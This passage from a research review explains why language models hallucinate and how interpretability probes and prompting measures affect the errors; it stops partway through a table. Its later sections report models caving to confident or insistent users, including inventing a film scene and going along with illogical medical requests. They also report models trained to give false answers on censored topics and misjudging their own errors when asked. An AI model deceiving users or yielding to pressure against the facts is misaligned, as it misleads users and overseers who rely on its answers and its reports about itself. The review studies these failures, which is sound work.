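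Guo and Li prove a rate-distortion theorem, which relates the amount of information stored to the resulting errors. The memory needed per fact, in bits, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the scores of facts and the scores of false claims, a measure of how different the two sets of scores are. Guo and Li then look for the scores that give the smallest error for a fixed amount of memory. They measure error by log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

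One might expect the best solution to be a lot of cautious, middling scores. Instead, every fact gets the same high score, most false claims get zero, and the remaining false claims get exactly the same high score as the facts. If the model stores *b* bits per fact:

- Share of false claims that score like facts = 2^(−*b*)

At 10 bits per fact, about one false claim in 1,000 looks like a fact, which can still be a very large number of claims. In one experiment, Guo and Li used a list of 10,000 ID numbers with 13 digits each. There are 10 trillion such numbers, so nearly 10 billion false ones would look exactly like the real ones at 10 bits per fact. About 31 bits per fact would be enough to store that list perfectly, so errors are not inevitable for a finite list. The number of bits per fact needed to avoid all errors becomes infinite only as the number of possible claims grows without limit.

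Could the model simply abstain when it has doubts? In this solution, the false claims that cause trouble have the same score as the facts, so any threshold that rejects them also rejects every fact. Guo and Li also consider models that make a yes-or-no decision about each claim, by whatever method. If *m* is the share of facts that the model rejects and *a* is the share of false claims that it accepts, it needs at least this much memory when facts are rare among the possible claims:

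- Bits per fact = (1 − *m*) log₂((1 − *m*)/*a*) + *m* log₂(*m*/(1 − *a*))

A model that recognizes every fact and accepts 1% of false claims needs about 6.6 bits of memory per fact. To accept only 0.1% of false claims with the same memory, it would have to reject about a quarter of the facts. A model that rejects everything accepts no false claims and needs no memory. Abstention can therefore prevent errors only if the model also gives up some correct answers or gets more memory. Search can help because it uses facts stored outside the model.

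Guo and Li's experiments fit the theory well. They trained small networks to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and some false strings scored as high as real ones. The difference between the scores of real and false strings, measured in bits per fact, was only about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the network's errors. When they fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on ID numbers and on real ISBNs (book identifiers), the difference was 14–22% above the minimum.

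It is less clear that memory limits the largest chatbots. Guo and Li argue that grammar and reasoning take up much of a model's capacity, which leaves little for rare facts. They cite an experiment in which a model with about 253 million weights was right only about 40% of the time about invented people who appeared four times in its training data. Leading models are far larger, and Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts they tested. Limited memory therefore explains errors about obscure people and publications better than errors about well-documented ones. It might also explain some invented references, which the singleton bound can't.

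### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that every language model will hallucinate, whatever its design, size or training data. In their framework, each input has exactly one correct output, and a model hallucinates if it ever gives a different one.

The proof uses a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor made famous. List every model, including every stage of its training, and list every question. Then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, it might look like this:

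| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | **Yes** |
| Correct answer, by definition | No | Yes | No |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once. Xu and colleagues also make every model wrong on infinitely many questions by setting the correct answer to the nth question to differ from the answers of the first n models.

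The proof is valid, but it has little to do with birthdays or legal cases. It shows that for any set of models one can construct a "truth" that they all get wrong somewhere, but not that real-world facts are such a truth. Xu and colleagues apply the result to the real world by saying that their formal world is part of it, which isn't enough to show that real questions have the answers their proof needs.

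Their argument is stronger for tasks that need more computation than a model can perform. Listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2^*n* steps, so no model with a modest time limit can do it for large *n*. But a model could say that the task is too large instead of giving a wrong list.

"I don't know" is a hallucination under the theorem's formal definition unless it is the one correct output. Yet Xu and colleagues also remark that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, and they limit their practical conclusion to models that eventually answer a question outside their training data. They also accept that the theorem doesn't apply to models that get information in other ways, such as from a database.

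In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the proof but deny that it explains practical failures. A model could fail on infinitely many questions that people hardly ever ask, such as every question longer than a million words, and almost no user would notice. Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable algorithm with enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes. They don't show that any real training set is large enough, and the singleton bound suggests that real training sets often aren't large enough for arbitrary facts.

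OpenAI's preprint disproves the claim that every possible system must hallucinate by describing one that wouldn't. The system combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to anything they don't cover. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates. The example is less persuasive for someone who wants a chatbot that can discuss nearly anything, because this system would abstain on most of what people ask.

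The calculator system is also badly calibrated, in that its output doesn't resemble ordinary text, but bad calibration alone wouldn't prevent errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study how often a model makes statements that were not in its training data, a tendency they call innovation. They keep two assumptions from Kalai and Vempala's earlier theorem, that true statements are rare among plausible ones and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If one unseen statement in 1,000 is true, then on average about 99.9% of the unseen statements a model makes will be false, whatever probabilities it gives them. More training data won't eliminate these errors as long as the model keeps making statements it hasn't seen.

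Assuming equal likelihood makes sense for birthdays but not for facts that follow a pattern. A model may correctly add two six-digit numbers even if it has never seen their sum. Das and Srivastava's framework also counts a statement as true only if it could occur in the source of the training data. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that doesn't occur there would count as a hallucination. Their result is therefore best read as a warning about arbitrary facts, where a model can avoid errors only by repeating what it has learned or abstaining.

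### What the theorems leave out

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contain no errors, so their theorems don't cover imitative falsehoods, which models learn from false text. They argue that more realistic assumptions would generally mean more errors. This argument is convincing for false training data, but less so for their assumption that people ask each question as often as it comes up in the training data. The error rate could be well below the singleton rate if people ask mostly about famous birthdays, or far above it if they ask mostly about obscure ones.

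The singleton bound also does not apply to summaries, because the facts are in the prompt. The more general inequality covers prompts, so it could in principle apply to unsupported additions in a summary, but calculating a figure from it requires knowing how well a model distinguishes faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. The theorems do not separate trivial errors from dangerous ones either. Kalai and colleagues count a long biography with one wrong date as an error, just like a biography that is entirely invented.

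The theories also differ on whether the model is uncertain when it states an error confidently. In the birthday example, the model gives each date a probability of about 1/365, so it has little confidence in its guess even if it states it without a hedge, and it will probably give a different date if asked again. If most errors are like this, a developer could detect them from the model's own uncertainty. In Guo and Li's theory, some false claims get the same high score as facts, so neither repeating the question nor setting a confidence threshold would expose them.

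## What a model's internal signals reveal about its errors

Kalai and colleagues' theory conflicts with Guo and Li's on whether a model's confident errors differ from the facts it recalls. Researchers can test this by examining the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for every token it reads or writes. Anyone who has the model's weights can record and change these numbers.

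### A familiar name and a missing fact

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, comes to answer or decline a question about a person. They looked for features, patterns in the model's activations that appear when the text involves a particular idea, and worked out which features strengthen or weaken others.

Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with pickleball. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologized and replied that it could find no record of him. The researchers explain the difference in four steps:

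1. The chat format activates "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
2. A name activates "unfamiliar name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is well known, such as Michael Jordan, features for that person activate "known answer" features.
4. The "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

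To test this, the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features during the Batkin question. The model then named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

The process can fail at the third step, because a model may recognize a name without having learned the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that other people wrote. The "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. If this account is right, models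 should be especially prone to invent facts about people whose names they recognize but whose details they haven't learned.

However, the Karpathy answer is a single natural error, and the researchers chose to present cases where their method worked. Some interventions also failed. Strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions that worked had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded they had found only part of the mechanism.

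### Earlier evidence from open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar signals in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. One feature responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

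They then asked the smallest model, which has 2 billion weights, 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined to answer almost all of them. It declined far fewer when they altered its weights so that it could no longer produce this feature. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

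The features came from Gemma's base version, yet they controlled refusals in the chat version. Fine-tuning had apparently connected refusal to an existing familiarity signal, which is a reason to expect training can change when a model abstains.

The "unknown" feature also interfered with recall. Certain model components, called attention heads, carry facts from a name to the place where the answer begins. They drew less on unfamiliar names, and strengthening the "unknown" feature made them draw less on famous ones too. Some of the refusals that Ferrando and colleagues produced may therefore have come from blocked recall as well as from a stronger tendency to decline. Their interventions were about twice the size of the model's normal activations at that point, so they show what the signal can do when strongly amplified but are weaker evidence of its influence in normal use.

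The model's answers reflected the signal poorly. When asked whether it was sure it knew a certain player or film, it leaned toward "yes" even for unfamiliar names.

### Predicting errors from activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether an answer is wrong. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compared probes with simpler signals in versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The probes worked best on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

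Each score below is an AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal, measured at the answer | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, math | Llama, trivia | Llama, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own verdict when asked | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Lowest score the model gave any answer token | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
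| Probe on activations | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The probes beat the models' stated verdicts every time, but the comparison is a little unfair because each probe had learned from right and wrong answers to the same kind of question. On other kinds of tasks, a probe rarely did better than the token scores alone. Probes did transfer somewhat between similar tasks, such as different sets of factual questions.

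Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. On trivia questions that Mistral usually got wrong but sometimes got right, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. The model's activations evidently contained information about the right answer that its usual output didn't reflect.

Their results give some support to both theories of error. Other probes could identify questions that led a model to produce many different answers, with AUROC values of 0.84–0.90. For questions where it kept repeating the same wrong answer, the values were only 0.59–0.67. Inside the model, a repeated error therefore looks much more like a fact than scattered guesses do, as Guo and Li's theory would suggest.

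### Neurons associated with hallucination

More recently, Gao, Chen and colleagues (*H-Neurons*, 2025) looked for the signal in individual neurons, the smallest computing units in a model. They sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then trained a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using only a few neurons. In each of six open models with 4 to 70 billion weights, the classifier used fewer than 0.1% of the neurons and was correct on 70–84% of new trivia answers. With the same number of randomly chosen neurons, accuracy was 56–68%, so some of the signal is spread widely through the model.

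The same neurons helped predict errors on biomedical questions and, in most of the models, on questions about things that don't exist. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, with 43% accuracy on those questions. The neurons also predicted errors in the base models, so the signal seems to form during pretraining.

When Gao and colleagues amplified these neurons, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises (such as that cats have feathers), abandon correct answers when users disputed them, and comply with harmful requests. The researchers call this over-compliance and suggest that guessing is one form of it. They caution that simply turning the neurons down isn't an adequate remedy.

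Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) support that caution in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They repeated the method with stricter labels on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. The chosen neurons again predicted errors. For the standard Gemma, the AUROC was 0.81 on trivia and 0.97 on biomedical questions, but only 0.63 on a set of web questions. However, switching off neurons that predict errors evidently does not always prevent the errors, since doing so lowered Gemma's trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%.

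The method could easily have selected other neurons instead of these. Across three sets of questions, it selected 22 neurons in Gemma, and 19 of them were strongly correlated with neurons it had not selected. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled data, the method often picked different neurons.

A detector trained on one subject may also fail on another. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained neuron-based detectors for six subject areas in five open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The average AUROC was 0.78 within a subject and 0.56 across subjects. The tasks, which included judging the mood of financial news, making moral judgments and finding security flaws in code, differed much more than those Gao and colleagues used. That may explain the apparent conflict with Gao and colleagues' success on biomedical questions. The result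 is therefore strong evidence against a universal error signal, but weaker evidence that a detector trained on history questions would fail on geography.

### Errors despite knowing the facts

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied the leading models of early 2026 using only their outputs in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fit two similar scientists except for one decisive fact, and asked models without web access to choose between the two names. A description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi but add that the person did not formulate special relativity. A model that follows the strong association between relativity and Einstein will wrongly choose Einstein.

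Two separate questions tested whether the model could correctly identify how the decisive fact applied to each scientist. In another version of the test, the prompt included both scientists' profiles.

| Model and setting | Wrong, names only | Wrong, when the model had answered both fact questions correctly | Wrong, with profiles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 3.4% |
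| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 19.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 7.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.1% | 2.6% | 0% |

In 36–80% of the errors, depending on the model and setting, the model had answered both fact questions correctly. The middle column is more informative than that range. Gemini's figure was 80%, but it knew both facts for 98% of all the questions, so nearly any error it made was likely to be on one of those questions. Gemini also helped write the questions, which may have given it an advantage.

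Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a theorem about shortcuts. Under its assumptions, the odds that a model gives the shortcut answer rather than the correct one are at least roughly the ratio of the misleading association's frequency in the training data to the correct one's. If the misleading association is nine times as common, the model will choose the wrong answer at least about 90% of the time. But the theorem assumes that once a prompt has named the two candidate answers, nothing else in it shifts the balance between them. That is much of what needs explaining, and the researchers acknowledge that strong evidence in a prompt can overcome a shortcut.

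A simpler explanation fits the scientist questions about as well. Supplying the profiles removed nearly all the errors, so the models could compare the candidates once they had the facts. They had trouble recalling the decisive fact when a question required it. Fame didn't explain the errors either, since every model erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one.

A second set of 500 everyday questions is better evidence of shortcuts, because the prompt contains everything the model needs. In the example that inspired the set, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. Error rates on the 500 questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning, with GPT at 8.8% and Claude at 16.2%.

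Errors of this kind are also hard to detect from a model's internal signals. On the scientist questions, three methods that use Llama 3.1 8B's activations had AUROCs of only 0.57–0.66.

### Facts that models are trained to withhold

Some models contain facts that their developers trained them not to state. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. When asked about these subjects, the models often refuse or give false answers, but occasionally they answer correctly. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about such subjects and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts.

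Three methods raised truthful answers most reliably:

- removing the chat format and having the model continue a transcript in which an "Unbiased AI" replies
- putting 16 correctly answered questions on other subjects into the prompt
- fine-tuning the model on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics

Fine-tuning the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, produced the largest gain. Over ten answers to each question, the share of facts the model revealed rose from 26% to 73%. The training examples contained none of these facts, so it must already have had them. The first two methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B.

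No method removed every false answer, and honesty scores fell when Casademunt and colleagues had the models continue the user's side of the conversation. Some of the successful methods may have worked by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. Even filling the prompt with unrelated chats helped, as did fine-tuning on an ordinary set of instructions.

When the researchers presented a censored model's own answers to it as another model's work, it classified them as true or false surprisingly well, almost as accurately as an uncensored model did. For Qwen3-32B, this worked better than a probe, so probing activations doesn't always reveal more than asking a well-chosen question. But when the researchers asked the smaller model directly whether its last reply had been inaccurate, it reported errors more often after truthful replies than after false ones.

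The study shows that a model can store a fact and consistently fail to state it, but it does not show how often this explains ordinary errors. These models are a special case because they learned to avoid certain answers. A chatbot that invents a birthday usually has not stored the correct date.

### Which errors can shrink without new facts

Better recall could correct many errors about obscure subjects, even in leading models. Calderon and colleagues found that these models had stored obscure facts only a few percentage points less often than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. Models also had trouble answering questions that reversed a fact, yet they recognized the right answer among several options as well as they did for questions in the original direction. More training text would do little to correct such errors. Reasoning before answering already corrects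 some of them, as it did for Claude and DeepSeek on the scientist questions.

An occasional correct answer doesn't prove that a model has stored the fact. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) had ten small base models answer each of 200 questions about recurring events 150 times. A model often gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, and they attribute the wrong ones to unstable recall. But if a question has 20 plausible answers, a model that guesses at random would average seven or eight correct answers in 150. They also found that correct answers resembled each other more than wrong ones did, but this doesn't show whether the model had stored the fact, since correct answers to the same question naturally agree.

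If the fact is missing from the model, as it may have been in the Karpathy example, no method of drawing out knowledge can produce it. A more accurate "known answer" signal would help the model decline instead of making an error, but a correct answer requires more training or an outside source.

### From small open models to the largest ones

Most of the evidence from activations comes from open models with 2 to 9 billion weights, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The main exceptions are Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gao and colleagues' larger models. Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so they mostly have to infer whether the same signals exist there.

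Activations probably help predict errors in leading models too, since they did so in models from several companies, with up to 70 billion weights. Controlling the errors by changing activations may work less well in leading models. Ferrando and colleagues' interventions had less effect on their larger models, and amplifying the neurons Gao and colleagues identified changed the three larger models less, on average, than the three smaller ones. The case that leading models have knowledge they don't use rests on the answers GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave when researchers asked about the same facts in different ways, rather than on activations.

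## What instructions in the prompt change

An instruction in the prompt can make a model more or less willing to answer, make it reason for longer, or change the length and form of its reply, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

When a model lacks a fact, an instruction can at most make it decline to answer, and may fail even at that. OpenAI reports that a model gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday even though the prompt told it to respond only if it knew.

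Instructions can greatly change how often a model guesses. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions when Kalai and colleagues didn't mention the scoring, but only 1.5% when they told it to always answer. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and its wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right.

### Stating the cost of a wrong answer

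Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if it states how the test scores wrong answers and abstentions. In February 2026 they put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of 2025, first without mentioning the scoring and then with a stated rule. The rules corresponded to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, which make answering worthwhile only above 0%, 50%, 75% and 90% confidence, respectively.

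The prompts offered partial credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer, the incentive is the same as with a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. A smaller trial with penalties in the prompt gave similar results.

The table shows net scores. The last two columns show scores with an added consistency check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

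| Model | Question only | Penalty stated | Check only | Penalty stated and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the penalty for wrong answers raised every model's net score, but by less than half of what was possible. GPT-5 answered about 44% of the questions wrongly when the prompt didn't mention scoring. Its score would have risen by 44 points if it had abstained on all of those and kept its correct answers, but it rose by only 13. Grok 4 gained 20 of a possible 47 points, and Gemini 3 Pro gained only 3 of 28.

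The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. At a penalty of 3, answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence, but a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct. Either the models applied the threshold badly or they overestimated their chances of being correct, in which case an instruction to answer only when sure is of limited use.

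Kalai and colleagues ran every model at its default settings without equalizing cost, so the table is better evidence about the instructions than about which model is best. They also acknowledge that people rarely include a confidence threshold in an ordinary question. A company could put one in its standing instructions, but it would have to either choose a single threshold for users whose stakes differ or write separate rules for different subjects.

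### Asking the same question twice

The consistency check needs no access to the model's weights:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model receives the question and both answers, and judges whether they agree.
3. If they agree, the user gets the first answer. If they don't, the user gets "I don't know".

This catches errors that change from one attempt to the next, like the three birthdays, but not errors that the model repeats. The next table gives the results when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The figures for wrong answers are accuracy minus net score, so rounding could put them off by a point.

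| Model | Correct, one answer | Correct, with check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, which suggests that most of these models' errors on obscure facts were unstable guesses. The models presumably made most of the remaining errors twice, as Guo and Li's theory would suggest, although the comparison step may have missed some conflicts.

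The check removed only a third of Claude Opus 4.5's errors. Opus had declined about a third of the questions before the check, compared with about 1% for Gemini, so it may have had fewer scattered guesses left to remove.

The check lowered accuracy by between 3 and 13 percentage points. A model loses a correct answer whenever its other attempt goes wrong, or when it misjudges two compatible answers as conflicting. The procedure also takes three calls to the model instead of one. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. At a penalty of 3, Gemini would score about −13 without the check and 34 with it, based on the figures in the table. GPT-5 would rise from about −83 to roughly zero, while Grok and Opus would improve but remain negative.

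When the prompt stated the scoring, the extra effort raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics remove the conflict between a high score and fewer hallucinations. But part of the improvement comes from a change of procedure. At a penalty of zero, they told the model never to abstain, so they had it pick the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two points. A developer could do the same on an ordinary accuracy test. Their stronger argument is that open rubrics let one model guess or abstain as the situation requires, and let a test measure how well it does both.

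### Warning that the prompt may be wrong

Some errors start with a false detail in the user's question. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested this in 2025 with fictional patient cases, each containing one invented disease, symptom or test. They ran the cases once as written and once with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*.

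*AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (Medical Economics, 2025) describes a test of six models on 300 cases, each containing an invented detail. A reply counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. Without a caution in the prompt, hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82.7% and averaged 66%. Adding the caution lowered the average to 44%. GPT-4o's rate fell more than the average, from 53% to 23%.

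Adding a single sentence to the prompt reduced the error rate by a third, from 66% to 44%. One of the senior researchers described the errors as cut "nearly in half", which somewhat overstates the drop. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, had no real effect. That makes sense if the model's most likely reply already treats the invented disease as real.

The scoring was lenient in counting a reply as a success if it never mentioned the false detail. Such a reply spares the doctor a made-up explanation but doesn't reveal the mistake in the patient's record. Every case also included something false, so a model that flagged every detail as doubtful would have scored perfectly. The rates therefore can't show how often the warning would make a model reject a real but rare disease, which is the main harm it might do.

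A single mitigation prompt had a much larger effect on a newer model, GPT-5. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found in *New Model, Old Risks?* that GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on an invented detail in 65% of runs without the prompt, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. The prompt lowered GPT-5's rate to 7.67%.

GPT-5 could clearly avoid most of these errors but did not do so by default. The way a question presents an invented term probably matters. Helmholtz HZI's *Score Calculation* describes a test of 57 models on 200 made-up species names, in which rates of moderate or extensive fabrication were at most 0.5% for the leading models and about 65% for the weakest. The models and subjects differ from those in the clinical tests, so the comparison is loose. But a bare question about an unknown species can direct attention to whether the species exists, while in the clinical tests the patient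 record mentions the unknown disease in passing and the question is about something else. A warning may work by drawing attention back to the doubtful term.

Reminders can also affect what models choose to do. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that in a 2026 study led by Mount Sinai, short safety reminders reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 models, and 19 of the 20 improved. Those choices were responses to prepared clinical instructions, so the result is little evidence about factual errors.

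### Brevity and confident users

An instruction unrelated to truth can also change how often a model is wrong. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from the AI testing company Giskard, used questions from satirical websites and joking forum posts in English, French and Spanish, asked as if they were serious. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. A model replied that Italy would send its Carabinieri under a confidential agreement between the two countries' leaders.

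Each of 17 models received about 430 such prompts with a neutral instruction or none, and about 446 with a request to be brief, such as "answer in a few words". GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were also among the 17, graded the replies by majority vote. Eleven of the 17 were significantly less resistant to misinformation when asked to be brief, with drops of up to 20%.

*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) suggests that a rebuttal takes more words than a false answer, because the model has to point out the false premise, explain the error and supply the truth. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a rebuttal can be as short as "There is no such plan." Perhaps a request for a few words also implies that the question has a simple answer, such as the name of a country. Either way, a company that asks for short replies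 to save money may get more errors, and should test whether it does.

Le Jeune and colleagues also varied how sure the user sounded. They presented false or controversial claims about subjects such as fictional diseases, urban legends and UFO sightings in 580 prompts. Some prompts were tentative ("I heard somewhere that..."), while others were confident or cited an authority, such as an extremely smart teacher. Confident wording made ten of the 17 models significantly worse at rejecting the claims, by up to 15%.

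Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the truth, can persist even when the model has the facts it needs. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes how GPT and other models complied with illogical medical requests although they had the information to object. Pressure later in a conversation can have the same effect. A chatbot may correctly reply that a film lacks a certain scene, then invent the scene in detail when the user presses it. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude and DeepSeek differed in how easily this happened.

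A user who wants to know whether a claim is true should therefore ask about it neutrally. This takes no extra effort, but it doesn't help people who already believe the claim, since they have no reason to question it.

### Reasoning before answering

Asking a model to work step by step is one of the oldest prompting techniques. Each step the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next, so recalling one fact can help it recall another. Many models from 2025 and 2026 reason this way without being asked, and users can often choose how much they do, so the instruction probably adds less than it used to.

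Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall stored facts. It is less reliable when the user's question is itself flawed, as on BullshitBench.

*Reasoning Isn't Enough* reports a related weakness in 4,800 judgments by eight models. The reasoning models were less inclined than the others to accept a statement as true regardless of whether it was, but still more inclined than people. Giskard (2025) likewise found in December that reasoning alone did not always fix the weaknesses it tested for, and that none of the newest flagship models were significantly more factual than their predecessors from 18 months earlier. This is consistent with the large gains in recall on AA-Omniscience, because resisting misinformation is a different skill from remembering specialist facts. Models released since December 2025 may have done better.

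### Checking a draft claim by claim

Chain-of-verification is a prompting procedure for longer answers:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It writes short questions that would test the claims in the draft.
3. It answers each question separately, preferably without seeing the draft.
4. It rewrites the draft to agree with those answers.

Hiding the draft in the third step makes the model less likely to repeat its own mistake. The procedure should work best when a model gets a fact wrong in a long answer but right when asked for it alone, a mismatch that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found. The rewrite can then correct the long answer.

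If the model gets the fact wrong both times, though, the draft will pass. If only the short answer is wrong, the rewrite will introduce an error. The model also has to check the right claims, and it may skip a detail that looks ordinary.

The two-sample check works on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. This is indirect evidence that separate verification would still help models of that generation, because both methods depend on the model giving a different answer when it tries again. The benefit is probably smaller for a model that already checks its claims while reasoning. Separate verification should help more with long texts than with single facts, because two whole biographies would differ in so many harmless ways that it would be hard to define agreement between them.

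### Asking how sure the model is

A user can ask a model to rate its confidence and ignore answers below some threshold. This adds only one sentence to the prompt, but it works only if the ratings are accurate. According to Kalai and colleagues, every reported accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam in mid-2025 was below 30%, and most models had calibration errors above 70%. The models must often have given wrong answers confidence ratings close to 100%.

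The models that Michael and colleagues tested in 2026 did much better, but on easier questions. They were still overconfident on the hard ones, where a warning would be most useful. A rating of 95% is therefore weak evidence that an obscure fact is correct. Comparing a model's ratings across questions may still help someone decide which answers to check first.

Accurate confidence ratings wouldn't prevent false statements either. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that answers every question wrongly and gives each answer 0% confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated, but a reader who ignores the ratings would see only false answers. They argue that in many applications it would be better to withhold such answers. Someone has to choose the confidence threshold for withholding an answer, and the negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 suggest that leaving this choice to the model is risky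 when errors do serious harm.

### Why the same sentence works differently

Prompting helps most with errors that a model could avoid using what it has already learned. A warning can lead the model to express doubt about an invented disease, extra reasoning can help it retrieve a stored fact, and a second attempt can show that the first answer was a guess. None of these helps much when the model has learned a falsehood well enough to repeat it every time. If the model never learned the fact, prompting can at best get it to abstain.

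The effect of an instruction also depends on what the model does without it. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46% because it had been declining about a third of the questions. The same instruction left Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at 71% because Gemini had already been answering nearly every question.

Models also differ in which parts of a prompt influence them. The next table shows which of the 17 models that Le Jeune and colleagues tested did significantly worse with each kind of wording.

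| | Worse when asked to be brief | No significant effect of brevity |
|---|---|---|
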